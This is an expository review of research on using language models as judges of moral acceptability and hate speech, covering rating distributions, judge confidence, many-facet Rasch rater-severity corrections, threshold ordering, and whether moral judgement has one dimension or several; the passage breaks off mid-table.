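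Some researchers have tried to reproduce this spread by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating each answer as a different person's. This often fails because the model's answers vary too little. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because of what they call the "correct answer" effect, in which different runs gave nearly the same answer to questions on topics such as politics and moral philosophy.

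There is little reason to expect repeated sampling from a model to reproduce the spread of human ratings. The model's probabilities describe how it would answer one question, and its developers may not have trained them to match the shares of people who hold each view. The retest of sacrificial dilemmas suggests that much of the variation in human ratings comes from lasting differences between people.

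Dillion and colleagues compared repeated sampling with asking the model directly for the distribution of people's ratings. In one method, the model estimated what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings. In another, it estimated the average and standard deviation, which the researchers turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. A third method added estimates of skewness and of whether the ratings had two peaks. A fourth averaged the results of the first two.

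The researchers measured the fit in several ways. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the human one. Earth mover's distance is how many points the answers would have to move on average. Suppose half of people answer −3 and half answer +3. One model predicts that everyone will answer 0, and another predicts that half will answer −2 and half +2. Both have a total variation distance of 1, because neither predicts an answer that anyone gave. But the earth mover's distance is 3 for the first model and only 1 for the second, which predicts that people are divided.

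Asking a model directly for the distribution generally worked better than taking 500 repeated samples, but the best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with its estimated shares, either alone or combined with the bell curve. GPT-3.5 was poor at estimating shares and did best with the average and standard deviation. Qwen3-32B had the smallest errors on the averages but gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. In scenarios where every method produced a usable answer, three of the four direct methods had a worse earth mover's distance for Qwen3-32B than repeated sampling did.

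A GPT model's estimates of the standard deviation were still far from exact, and their correlation with the true figures ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. A developer could use such estimates to find cases where people probably disagree, but would still need a survey to learn how many people hold each view.

### Other countries and individual people

The correlations were lower outside the American scenarios. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B predict the average answers to 36 questions about family values in 32 countries. The survey data came out after both models were trained. Across countries and questions, the correlation with the actual averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. Some of the drop from 0.97 is probably because opinions about family life vary less than ratings of cruelty and rescue.

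Llama again had a lower correlation but a smaller mean squared error, 0.34 compared with 0.43. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and least accurate for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan. Llama was most accurate for India and South Africa. These errors don't follow the divide between Western and non-Western countries found in the study Dolan describes, although that study used a different questionnaire and different models.

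Predicting one person's answers was harder still. The researchers gave Llama each participant's age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area, then asked it to answer as that person. Its answers correlated at only 0.28 with the participants' real ones. A model that predicts average answers well may therefore predict an individual's answers poorly.

### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

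A developer could send a judge's uncertain cases to human raters if the judge were less confident when its score was far from people's. Dillion and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after scoring each scenario. The models were less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, with a correlation of −0.44 between GPT-5's confidence and the standard deviation of the human ratings.

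Confidence was much less useful for finding the models' own errors. Its correlation with the size of the error was −0.21 for GPT-3.5, −0.02 for GPT-5 and +0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini tended to be more confident when its ratings were further from people's. GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios would confuse people had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. These predictions could help researchers remove unclear scenarios before they pay for human ratings.

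### Averages and single answers

Researchers who compare chatbots usually average many scores for each one, and agreement on these averages can be higher than agreement on a single answer. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models. Three model judges rated all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The ratings covered five traits, such as caution and wordiness, and were not moral ratings.

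People agreed only modestly about single answers, with an ICC between 0.18 and 0.43 depending on the trait. When Contreras averaged each model's ratings, typically about 37, reliability rose to between 0.31 and 0.62. The correlations between people's averages and the judges' averages ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution, with a mean of 0.51. Noise in the human ratings lowers these correlations, and correcting for it would raise the one for caution to about 0.8. A judge that can rank chatbots may still be unreliable when scoring a single answer.

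Contreras also found a problem with checking models against other models. The chatbots' own descriptions of how responsive they were correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was only just statistically significant. If it is real, the judges and the chatbots rate responsiveness in a similar way that differs from how people rate it, and adding more model judges wouldn't reveal this.

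Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, checked a model judge against both models and people. They used GPT-4o to score how strongly answers expressed values such as security or benevolence, rather than how acceptable the answers were. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.874 with the tested models' ratings of themselves. In a second check, correlations among GPT-4o, another model judge and three students were between 0.735 and 0.804, and GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. The second check is more informative because it includes people. Correlation was a reasonable measure here. It can't detect whether a judge is equally lenient to every answer, but that leniency would not have affected the results because Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's average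 before comparing models.

### Treating the model as one more annotator

Comparing a model with an average also gives it an advantage over individual people, whose ratings may be far from the average. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) instead compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with individual annotators, using over 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. The annotators and models decided whether a text expressed a concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They did not rate how acceptable anything was.

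Their method doesn't assume that the majority is right. It estimates how often each annotator misses a concern that is present and how often they report one that is absent, and uses these error rates to weigh the annotator's labels. For each text,

probability that the concern is present ∝ how common it is × the probability of each annotator's label if it is present

Suppose 10% of texts express a concern with loyalty, and each annotator notices half of these but wrongly reports loyalty in 5% of the rest. If one person reports loyalty in a text, the odds that the concern is present are 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.05, or a 53% chance. If a second person judges the text independently, the chance rises to 92% if they also report loyalty and falls to 37% if they don't.

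Skorski and Landowska added each model to the pool as one more annotator. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed an average of 19.4% of the concerns that the method estimated to be present, while people missed 52.7%. But the models gave false alarms in 16.1% of the other cases, compared with 10.1% for people.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common the concern is. On Reddit comments, Claude missed 7.9% of those that expressed sanctity and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the others. If 200 out of 10,000 comments express sanctity, it would find about 184 of them but also flag about 930 that don't, so roughly five of every six flags would be wrong. The rankings on Reddit are also coarse, because only six people labelled that collection.

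*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared seven older models with Reddit users on 10,826 dilemmas about who was in the wrong. It used the verdict in the highest-voted comment as the human verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict most, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. GPT-4 and the users cleared the narrator at almost the same rate (75% and 76.4% of the time), but they often cleared different narrators. An alpha of 0.34 implies that GPT-4 matched the users' verdict on roughly 73% of dilemmas, slightly below the 76.4% that a judge would match by clearing every narrator.

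Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models were much more consistent with themselves than with one another. Repeated verdicts had an alpha of 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku, but GPT-4's alpha with GPT-3.5 was only 0.31. Llama 2 7B blamed the narrator alone in 79.2% of dilemmas. Even so, the models' combined votes were a useful guide to Reddit users' verdicts. For the two most common verdicts, the share of users who gave a verdict rose with the number of models that gave it.

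### What if people are wrong?

Human ratings are the right standard for a judge meant to predict what a particular group of people would say. For a judge meant to recognise wrongdoing, human ratings are useful only as far as people recognise it themselves. When separate groups of people rated a cruel prank and a war crime, they often rated the prank as equally bad or worse. A judge that rated the war crime as worse would score lower on agreement with those averages than one that repeated the mistake.

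Skorski and Landowska looked for such cases by asking an independent expert to examine texts where models had found many more moral concerns than people had. The expert sided with the models on most of these texts, which suggests that some of the models' apparent false alarms were correct. But one expert's opinion is limited evidence, and the check didn't cover texts where people had found concerns that the models missed.

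People sometimes prefer a model's moral reasoning to their own group's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes an experiment in which participants rated GPT-4o's reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of both a representative sample of Americans and an expert ethicist. The participants may have recognised better arguments or been impressed by fluent writing. Either way, this preference would not have raised the model's score in a test that only compared its ratings with the public's.

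Snoswell and colleagues object that such tests focus on whether models match people's judgements of carefully chosen scenarios, and may not assess the moral reasoning that models need in real use. For example, two model judges might both rate the nurse's snooping at −3, close to the human average, but one might do so because the nurse had no permission to read the file, and the other because it recognises a familiar combination of words about nurses and private records. If the neighbour had asked the nurse to check the file, the first judge would give a much higher rating, while the second would still give −3.

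## Are some raters harsher than others, and can that be corrected?

Two model judges can rank the same cases about equally well and still give them very different scores. Sunkavalli tested 12 model judges on a set of Portuguese school essays, and each judge's scores correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. But on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. On English essays that two trained people had each marked, the strictest and most lenient judges' averages were 15–33% of the scale apart, while the two people's averages differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually spread out more than two people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

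A rater's severity is how much they demand before choosing a higher category, so a severe essay marker gives low marks. The word is confusing on a scale where higher numbers mean more wrong or more hateful, because a severe rater is then less likely to condemn.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that explains each answer on a test by the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the late 1980s the psychometrician John Linacre extended it to raters. His many-facet Rasch model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one category over the category just below it:

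log(probability of category k ÷ probability of category k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the level of the case, such as how wrong an act is.
- δ, the difficulty of the item, which is the question the rater answers. "Should this person go to prison?" is more difficult than "Was this impolite?" because an act has to be worse to get a yes.
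- α, the rater's severity.
- τₖ, the category threshold, which is the extra hurdle between category k − 1 and category k.

Suppose raters say how much they agree that the nurse who read a neighbour's file should lose her job. The act has a level of 2, the item has a difficulty of 1.5, and the threshold between "neither" and "agree" is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 2 − 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0, so "agree" and "neither" are equally likely. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −1, so the odds are e⁻¹, or 0.37 to 1. The second rater's chance of choosing "agree" rather than "neither" is therefore 27%, compared with 50% for the first rater.

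The same one-logit difference in severity changes the probability less when the answer is nearly certain. If the first rater had a 98% chance of choosing the higher category, the second would have about a 95% chance. This is why the model subtracts severity from the log-odds and not from the ratings.

Researchers can estimate severity only if the raters' cases overlap. If one person rates only petty rudeness and another rates only torture, the difference between their ratings could come from the cases or from the raters' severity. Two raters who share no cases can still be compared, as long as a chain of shared cases connects them through other raters.

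Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built such a chain for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 people in the United States. Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that many others also rated. For each comment that targeted a group, they answered ten questions, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised the group or called for genocide.

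The estimated difficulties mostly followed the order the researchers expected, from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide. The comments' scores had a reliability of 0.94, but the researchers had deliberately collected many supportive and many very hateful comments, which raises reliability.

Individual answers were much less consistent. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), a later description of the data, reports a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions in their original form. Kennedy and colleagues argue that low agreement need not be a problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers to the same question. The model requires each rater to be consistently strict or lenient.

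### What a correction can remove

Subtracting a constant would completely correct judge B in the opening example, but it helps real judges less. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how far each judge's scores were from people's on average, then subtracted that difference from the judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, or to 167 when the estimate used only ten essays. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays and noise in the human marks.

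The correction matters more when there is a pass mark. It cut the share of all essays that one strict judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that the judge wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were therefore still wrong after the correction.

A single correction also fails when a rater is harsher on some kinds of cases than on others. Suppose a rater is 1 logit too lenient on invasions of privacy and 1 logit too harsh on violence. These errors average to zero, so the correction changes nothing, although every rating is off by a logit. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in two of the four sets of English essays, where the judges were stricter on better essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

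A rater's severity can depend on whom a comment targets. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) estimated two severities for each of 4,276 raters in the hate speech corpus, one for comments about Black people and one for comments about white people. When an equally hateful comment targeted Black people rather than white people, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful category were 1.42 times as high, and the typical white rater's were 0.97 times as high.

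Researchers can add a term to the model for each combination of rater and target group, but each person rated only 26 comments, so most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It also isn't clear that researchers should remove the difference. Black raters may recognise insults that other people miss, and correcting their ratings would then discard that knowledge. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the pattern bias because there is no agreed right answer to compare the ratings with.

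### Nine models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine language models the same ten questions. They first placed the models on the scale derived from people's answers, using the reference set of 70 comments and keeping the comments' levels and the questions' difficulties fixed. All nine models had a lower severity than the median person, meaning they were more inclined to judge a comment hateful.

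| Model | Severity in logits | Chance of the higher category when a rater with severity 0 has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

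A moderation system that replaced GPT-5.4 with Llama 3.3 would therefore flag many more comments, even if the two models ranked the comments identically. These values may not hold for later versions. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points.

Sachdeva and Boudol then estimated severity for 33 models and compared it with a general capability index. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tended to be less likely to rate comments as hateful. Better judgement could explain this, but newer models also differ from older ones in training and in how much they reason before answering. Many of the 33 models came from the same few companies, so they are not independent evidence.

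The researchers built a second scale from the nine models' answers alone, using 5,990 comments. The comments' scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with their scores on the human scale. The two scales therefore ordered the comments similarly, but this figure alone is not enough to show that they are nearly interchangeable.

The gaps in difficulty between the milder questions, such as those about respect and insults, were similar for people and models, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. More consistent answers stretch a Rasch scale, because its unit depends on how random the answers are. But greater consistency alone would also have widened the gaps between the milder questions, so the models probably did treat the severe questions differently.

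Two comments illustrate the difference. In one, the commenter swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. The other described violence against disabled people. Both people and models rated it as violent, but 75% of people also rated it as calling for genocide, compared with one model. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally.

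The models applied the general label "hate speech" more often than their overall severity would predict. Subtracting each model's severity would therefore still leave it using this label too often and reporting dehumanisation or violence too rarely.

### High agreement on a scale that doesn't work

If a rating scale works as intended, each category threshold is higher than the one before, so "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". When the thresholds are out of order, at least one option between the lowest and highest is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is.

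Suppose a question has three options, "no", "unsure" and "yes", and the other terms in the model add up to 0. The table shows the chance of each answer.

| Thresholds | No | Unsure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 (in order) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1, then −1 (out of order) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, raters mostly answer "no" or "yes" even when a comment is exactly in the middle of the scale. They are answering a yes-or-no question, although the scores 0, 1 and 2 look like three grades of hatefulness.

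The nine models' thresholds were in order on the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attacking or defending a group. One threshold was out of place on the questions about insults and status. The thresholds followed no general order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

This doesn't show that models use the scale worse than people. Kennedy and colleagues had already merged options for human raters because people didn't distinguish between them consistently. They reduced the questions about violence and genocide from five options to two, and calls for genocide may not have five distinct degrees to rate.

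Sachdeva and Boudol also measured agreement on the 70 reference comments. The last column gives the average weighted kappa between each model and the median human answer. Weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Average kappa, model and median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
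| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Humiliation | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Status | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Attacking or defending | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on every question except genocide. People's alphas were higher on the reference comments than in the corpus as a whole, probably because the researchers had picked those comments to represent clearly different levels of hatefulness.

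The models' alpha was 0.76 for both the violence question and the attacking-or-defending question, but the thresholds were in order only for the attacking-or-defending question. Alpha measures whether raters give the same answers, not whether a higher answer reflects a more hateful comment. If the models agreed on every comment but only ever answered "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree", alpha would be 1 even though the three middle options were useless.

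Models can also agree with each other because they share an interpretation of the question that people don't. Eight of the nine models labeled the comment about disabled people as not calling for genocide, but most people said it did. The models' alphas were almost equal for respect and the overall hate speech label, but their average kappa with people was 0.92 for respect and 0.70 for the hate speech label.

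### Question order and target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, so that the models answered the one about genocide first. Most of the models became less likely to rate comments as hateful. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. It was largest for GPT-OSS, whose odds of choosing a higher category fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

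Asking each question in a separate prompt mostly preserved the ranking of the models by severity (rank correlation 0.85), but MiniMax's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. Researchers therefore need to re-estimate a model's severity correction if they change the prompt.

The models' severity also depended on the group that a comment targeted. The researchers estimated an adjustment for each combination of the nine models and 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity would predict. Most also rated comments about Jewish people as more hateful than predicted, and comments about gay people as less hateful. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally gave less hateful ratings than predicted, while the less capable ones gave more hateful ratings.

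These adjustments are relative to the scores that human raters gave the same comments. More than 80% of the raters in the corpus identified as white, and the earlier study found that people were quicker to notice hate against their own group. If human raters underestimated how hateful some comments about Muslims were, a model that judged those comments correctly would look oversensitive.

### From hate speech to moral acceptability

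Severity is calculated the same way on any rating scale, and the reason to check thresholds as well as agreement is also the same. But the hate-speech results may not carry over to ethical ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes models quick to label a comment as hate speech when negative language appears near the name of a group. That effect, if it exists, gives no reason to expect the same models to condemn the nurse more readily than people do.

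A constant correction for a rater's severity is also less plausible for moral acceptability than for hate speech. The hate speech questions all concern hostility towards a group, and the researchers arranged them in advance from mild to extreme. Moral scenarios include lies, thefts, betrayals and invasions of privacy, and a person can easily be strict about some of these and relaxed about others. Many moral datasets ask only one question about each act. Researchers can still estimate severity from one question if raters share enough cases, but they can't compare answers across questions, as they did to discover the models' unusual reading of "genocide".

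*Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text* (Barney, Wind and Krishna, 2026) applies Rasch methods to a subject closer to ethics. Language models rate from 1 to 10 how honestly and skilfully a text uses principles of persuasion. Two design choices show why a good fit to the Rasch model would not establish validity. The researchers had GPT-4 write 200 of the roughly 500 texts to be extremely ethical or extremely unethical, which makes high reliability easier to achieve. One example prompt asks for a rating of ethical persuasion but defines the points on the scale by how often the text uses words such as "we" and "our", which language models could count very consistently without measuring ethics.

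### When the answers don't fit the model

The Rasch model assumes that all the questions measure a single dimension, and that every question and every rater separates mild cases from serious ones equally sharply. When data don't fit the model, researchers in the Rasch tradition keep it and look for a fault in the questions, the answer options or the raters, whereas statisticians usually look for a better model. A critic can object that the Rasch approach treats real features of people's judgements as defects in the data.

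Kennedy and colleagues removed 24% of their raters, either because the raters' answers were much more or much less random than the model predicted, or because the raters rarely said that a comment targeted any group. Further checks, such as how quickly people finished, raised the share removed to 31.6%. Many of these people were probably careless. Each person rated 26 comments, at least six of which targeted a group, but one cluster of raters reported a target in only about one.

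However, the test of randomness can't distinguish careless raters from those with unusual opinions. Someone who sincerely thinks snooping is worse than burglary would give answers that are unlikely under the model. If researchers removed everyone like this from a moral dataset, the remaining ratings would fit a single dimension better because they would exclude people who disagree about which wrongs are worse.

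Defenders of the Rasch model reply that its strict assumptions make the scores comparable. More flexible models give each question its own slope, which is how sharply its answers change as comments become more serious. Suppose that for a comment at level θ, the log-odds of a "yes" are θ − 1 for question A and 3 × (θ − 1.5) for question B. At level 0, the chance of a yes is 27% for A and 1% for B. At level 3, it is 88% for A and 99% for B. B is less likely than A to get a yes for a mild comment but more likely for a serious one, so neither question marks a higher level of hatefulness in general. In a Rasch model, the order of the questions is the same for every comment.

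They also argue that a poor fit is useful information. If the answers don't lie on one dimension, a single score was never justified, and a more flexible model could hide the problem by fitting the data anyway. This is a good reply when researchers rewrite a question or report several scores because of a poor fit, but it is less convincing when they remove raters and still report a single score.

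The hate speech data don't show whether one dimension is enough. In their description of the corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues report that answers about violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the other eight questions. This could indicate a second dimension, but it could also happen with only one, because few comments are extreme enough to get a yes on either question, and the rest get the same low answer however insulting they are.

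Researchers can also relax some of the assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity across cases "may be unrealistic", and describes models that allow some raters to be more consistent than others. These models can give an erratic rater less weight without removing them, but they can't show whether the rater is careless or has unusual opinions. Researchers need a second round of ratings to find that out.

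## Do moral judgements vary along one dimension or several?

A Rasch model, like any single ethical score, puts every case on one line. This makes sense only if words such as "acceptable", "wrong" and "blameworthy" all refer to the same quality, and if the wrongness of acts varies in degree rather than in kind. Psychologists have tested both assumptions.

### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) lists the questions researchers have used to measure moral judgement. Some researchers asked how bad an act was, and others asked whether it was wrong, permissible or appropriate, or how much blame the person deserved.

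In one experiment that Malle reviews, 740 Americans read about 15 acts and rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that each was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Each person saw only one of the four adjectives. The average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", and the choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variance. The gaps were larger for some acts. Disgusting ways of eating averaged 4.0 for "wrong" but 3.4 for "forbidden", and victimless taboos such as incest averaged 6.2 for "wrong" but 5.6 for "blameworthy". The researchers concluded that the wording had a negligible influence.

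Similar averages don't prove that the words mean the same thing. Each participant used only one adjective, so the experiment couldn't show whether the people who found an act most wrong also found it most blameworthy.

In a second experiment, 660 people used six terms to judge the same act, a small wrong that prevents a greater harm. They read versions in which the act was legal, the act was illegal, or its legality was not stated. On a seven-point scale, their average condemnation was 3.4 when the act was legal and 4.4 when it was illegal. Legal status explained 3.1% of the variance in ratings of "impermissible", but only 1.5–1.8% for each of the other terms. People may therefore think more about rules when they judge permissibility, but the difference between terms was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for variation between the five dilemmas.

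Malle argues that moral judgements fall into four classes, though some of the details are speculative:

| Judgement | What people usually judge | What they take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Anything, including accidents | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Permissible or forbidden | An intentional act, often before it happens | The act and the norm that covers it |
| Wrong | An intentional act that has happened | The act and the person's mental states |
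| Blameworthy | A person, for an act or an unintended outcome | The outcome, who caused it, intention, reasons, and whether the person could have prevented it |

A hospital's rules settle whether a nurse is permitted to read a neighbour's file, but how much people blame her also depends on why she did it. They may blame her less if she feared that the neighbour was in danger. They may still blame her for opening the file by mistake if she could and should have checked the name first. A short description often leaves out such facts, and two raters may make different assumptions about them.

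In an experiment on diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, 65% of participants said diverting it was permissible. In another group, 49% called it wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" meant "not permissible". However, the first group judged the act before it happened and the second judged it afterwards, so the timing may explain some of the gap.

Malle thinks rating scales can hide such differences, because people tend to treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter. In a large collection of American English, "bad" appeared in graded phrases such as "how bad" 216 times as often as in categorical ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. People who rate permissibility on a seven-point scale therefore have to grade something they may not think has degrees.

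In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya instead attribute earlier studies' results to the choice of scenarios. They asked people about everyday choices in which someone stays within their rights but behaves badly, such as refusing to change seats so that newlyweds can sit together. On sliders from 0 to 100, these acts averaged about 36 for goodness, on the bad side of the midpoint, but about 62 for permissibility. A second group rated them as both wrong and permissible. In later experiments, people's views about the person's rights predicted their ratings of permissibility but not of wrongness, while their views about the person's character predicted wrongness but not permissibility. Murray and colleagues did not find this split in sacrificial dilemmas, which helps to explain why earlier studies missed it.

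The choice of term therefore makes little difference for many acts but can reverse the verdict on others. A scale from "acceptable" to "wrong" cannot represent an act that is both. Two raters may agree that the passenger who keeps his seat has a right to it and is selfish, yet one may give him a high score because of his right and the other a low score because of his selfishness.

### How factor analysis finds dimensions

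Even if everyone understands "wrong" the same way, acts may be wrong for different reasons. Researchers usually look for such differences with factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Suppose many people rate shoplifting, fraud, a punch and a stabbing. If people who judge shoplifting unusually harshly also judge fraud harshly, but judge the two assaults no more harshly than others do, the ratings have at least two dimensions, one for property and one for violence.

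The method starts from the correlation between every pair of ratings and looks for a few factors that could account for them. In principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, each component has an eigenvalue, and its share of the variance is

share of variance = eigenvalue ÷ number of acts rated

A component with an eigenvalue of 1 explains as much variance as a single act.

Correlations don't depend on average ratings. If everyone rated murder 9 and littering 2, that agreement would have no effect on the analysis. Factor analysis of this kind therefore finds how raters differ from one another, which may not match how acts differ.

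For *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, the criminologist Stephen Gottfredson (1981) had 1,024 students rate the seriousness of 162 offences from 1 to 15. In an analysis that kept the information about averages, the main component reflected agreement on how serious each offence was and explained 31% of the variance. A second component, which he thought reflected how relevant an offence was to the idea of seriousness, explained another 21%.

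Gottfredson then analysed ordinary correlations and found six components that together explained 44% of the variance. Property offences accounted for 12% and victimless or vice offences for 11%. Violence and offences against the social order, such as racial discrimination and pollution, each accounted for about 6%, and serious drug offences and fraud each accounted for about 4%. He found very similar components in two random halves of the sample.

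Some of the remaining 56% must be random error, which no set of dimensions could explain. In the retest of sacrificial dilemmas, about a third of the variation between people was error. If the same were true of these offences, the six components would explain roughly two thirds of the variation that persists from week to week.

The six groups' average ratings overlapped, so the groups differed in more than seriousness. A fraud and an assault could have the same average for different reasons. Gottfredson compares seriousness with the "bigness" of sticks. People would roughly agree on which sticks are big, but would hesitate to say whether a short, heavy stick is bigger than a long, light one.

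The same data can also support a single dimension. The six shares above come from rotation, which redistributes the variance so that each component is tied more closely to a particular group of offences. Before rotation, the first component explained 27% of the variance and the second only 6%. This large first component may mean that some people condemn all crime more strongly than others. It may also mean that some people choose higher numbers, which is a difference in how severely they rate and not evidence that all crimes share one quality.

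### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, the basis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, predicts five dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* describes acts that people rate for wrongness, such as a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin (care), an employee undermining her boss's ideas in front of others (authority) and a morgue worker eating pizza off a dead body (purity).

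Even within one country, answers to the questionnaire do not divide neatly into these five concerns. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) collected earlier tests of the full questionnaire. In a sample of 26,014 Americans, the five-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.824, well below the usual standard of 0.95, and in several student samples the index was below 0.7. Five-factor models still usually fitted better than models with fewer factors.

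Zakharin and Bates then built a model that fitted well in five samples totalling 11,496 people. It split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity, making seven foundations. It also needed broader factors, including one that influenced every answer. They call this a "general/acquiescence factor" because it could reflect either a general concern with morality or a habit of agreeing with questions. The model's good fit therefore supports several dimensions, but doesn't show whether what they have in common is moral.

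Ratings of particular acts have not produced a clear factor structure either. In *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?*, Italians rated how acceptable various violations were. The fit index was 0.730 for a five-factor model and 0.695 for a two-factor model.

*Moral Foundations and Obesity* describes a Spanish version of the questionnaire in which five factors explained 52.1% of the variance. The five largest of 30 components would explain at least 17% even if all the answers were unrelated, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. A common rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, gave seven factors rather than five.

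The Spanish scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.66, but their reliabilities were only 0.67 and 0.72. Correcting for this with Spearman's attenuation formula gives an estimated correlation between the true scores of 0.66 ÷ √(0.67 × 0.72) = 0.95. In this sample, people who cared more about harm were almost exactly the people who cared more about fairness, unless a habit of agreeing inflated both scores.

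Harm and unfairness are different even if the same people object to both, just as height and foot length are different measurements even though taller people tend to have longer feet. A case can be very unfair and do little harm.

### Is harm behind every wrong?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues propose a simpler account, the theory of dyadic morality. They argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. On this view, people who condemn a disloyal or impure act also see harm in it, perhaps to a family, a soul or society.

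Some experiments support a role for harm. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports five studies of how people judge unhealthy behaviour. In two of them, the researchers varied how much a behaviour harmed other people, to test whether participants would then treat it as more of a moral matter. The researchers concluded that people moralise health behaviours they think are harmful. This shows that perceived harm can increase condemnation, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

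People also see harm in acts that researchers classify as impure. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants rated both kinds of act for both qualities:

| | Rated harmfulness | Rated impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm violations | 5.09 | 4.19 |
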